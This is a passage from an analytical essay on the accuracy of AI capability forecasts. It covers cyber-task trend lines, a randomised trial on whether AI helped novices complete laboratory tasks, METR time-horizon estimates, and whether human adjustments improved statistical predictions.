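Later models also exceeded the trend that the UK's AI Security Institute had fitted to models' performance on cyber tasks. One model above a trend line is weak evidence, since about half of the points should fall above a line through the middle of the data. Several successive models above the line are stronger evidence, because they suggest that the slope has changed. The gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview also complicates the comparison, because the model's position relative to the trend depends on which version the institute tested.

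### Strong test scores and a weak laboratory result

By mid-2025, the best models were outscoring most virologists at troubleshooting. The randomised trial with 153 novices described earlier tested whether such models could help a novice in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, and it is apparently the trial that Active Site asked the forecasters about. Of the novices who could use AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it.

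These percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so one more success in the AI group would have almost removed the difference. The 95 per cent interval for the effect of AI runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. In relative terms, AI could have cut the completion rate to about a fifth or almost tripled it. If AI had doubled the rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant effect.

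Completing a whole sequence is also hard, so a small study can miss a meaningful improvement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sequence has three steps and novices succeed at each 40 per cent of the time, so 6.4 per cent complete all three. If AI raises the chance at each step to 45 per cent, 9.1 per cent complete the sequence. That increase would matter to an attacker who can recruit many people or try repeatedly, but it is far too small for a study of 153 participants to detect.

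The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. Its result also applies only to models from mid-2025. GPT-5, released in August of that year, has a time horizon of 3.4 hours on METR's software tasks, compared with 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released six months later. Models' ability to help with laboratory work may not have improved at the same rate, but the trial cannot rule out larger effects from current models.

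Still, the trial shows that the test scores overstated how much the model would help novices in the laboratory. The scores measured the model's knowledge, which was only one of the things that success in the trial depended on. A troubleshooting question gives the model a description of the problem, and the model has to identify the cause. In the laboratory, a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough for the model to diagnose, and then carry out the remedy by hand.

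### The direction of the errors

Forecasts of when models would reach a level on a test have mostly been too late, including those from the biology panel, the superforecasters on time horizons and the institute's cyber trend. The biology panel's error of almost five years was by far the largest in this section. Epoch AI's error of 0.9 doublings on a time horizon amounts to about four months of progress, but its task was easier because it was estimating the ability of existing models from their benchmark scores, while the panel was predicting the ability of future models.

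The errors in estimates for existing models show no such consistent direction. Epoch AI's index was too low for two models and too high for one. The crowd's estimates were too low for one model and too high for the other, by nearly the same amount. For Mythos Preview, one method slightly underestimated the 80 per cent horizon and another overestimated it by 0.8 doublings. The horizon was measured on a version of the model that neither method had scores for.

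Experts underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test, but in the laboratory trial, AI helped novices less than many would have inferred from that match. These errors run in opposite directions, so an evaluator who adds a general margin for faster-than-expected AI progress would correct the first and make the second worse. The margin belongs on forecasts of test results, and evaluators need to judge separately how much a given result would help someone do harm.

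### Whether human adjustment helped

This evidence is not yet enough to show whether people improve automated estimates. That would take at least 44 checked estimates, even under favourable assumptions, according to the earlier calculation for a formula and a person with different errors. The table of time-horizon forecasts has only seven, covering five models.

Those seven are not a fair sample either. Forecasters are more likely to write about a striking miss than an ordinary result, and journalists are more likely to repeat it. High forecasts are also the least likely to get a proper check, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure very long time horizons. For example, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* predicted 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7, which is beyond the tasks' reliable range. In its May 2026 update, METR listed that model among the recent ones without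 a time horizon.

Changes to the test can determine whether an estimate appears too high or too low. Ho and colleagues' fitted line gives 181 minutes for GPT-5, which is 0.4 doublings above METR's original result of 138 minutes. METR's January 2026 update used a larger set of tasks and raised the result to 214 minutes, so the same estimate is now 0.2 doublings too low. The shift was bigger for Opus 4.5 at 80 per cent reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported 27 minutes in the original test, and the corrected figure from the new test is 49. If someone had adjusted an estimate from 27 to 40 minutes, the change would have appeared to be a mistake in December, but by March it would have appeared to improve the estimate.

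Few forecasters publish the estimate they started from, but Cotra did. She raised hers from just under 20 hours to 24. If her later guess of more than 100 hours proves correct, that change went in the right direction but covered only about a tenth of the distance, measured in doublings.

The forecaster's small reduction for GPT-5.3 Codex, from roughly 8.7 hours to 8.25, helped a little. For Opus 4.6, he recorded that he distrusted the high figure because developers select flattering benchmarks. He reasonably worried about this, but Opus 4.6 turned out to be better at long tasks than he expected. Given METR's corrected result of 12 hours, lowering the estimate to 8.7 hours improved it only if the statistical model's estimate was above about 16.5 hours. Against METR's first result of 14.5 hours, the model's estimate would have had to be above 24 hours.

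METR made the most successful adjustment of the three. The top of its first interval for Opus 4.5 was 20 hours 25 minutes, but METR said it would be surprised if the true figure was above 20 hours. It based this on experience with the model, benchmark scores and tasks outside the time-horizon set, none of which the statistical interval took into account. A month later, METR more than doubled its number of long tasks, and the top of the interval fell to about 12 hours. The prediction was cautious, though, and METR made both the judgement and the measurement that supported it.
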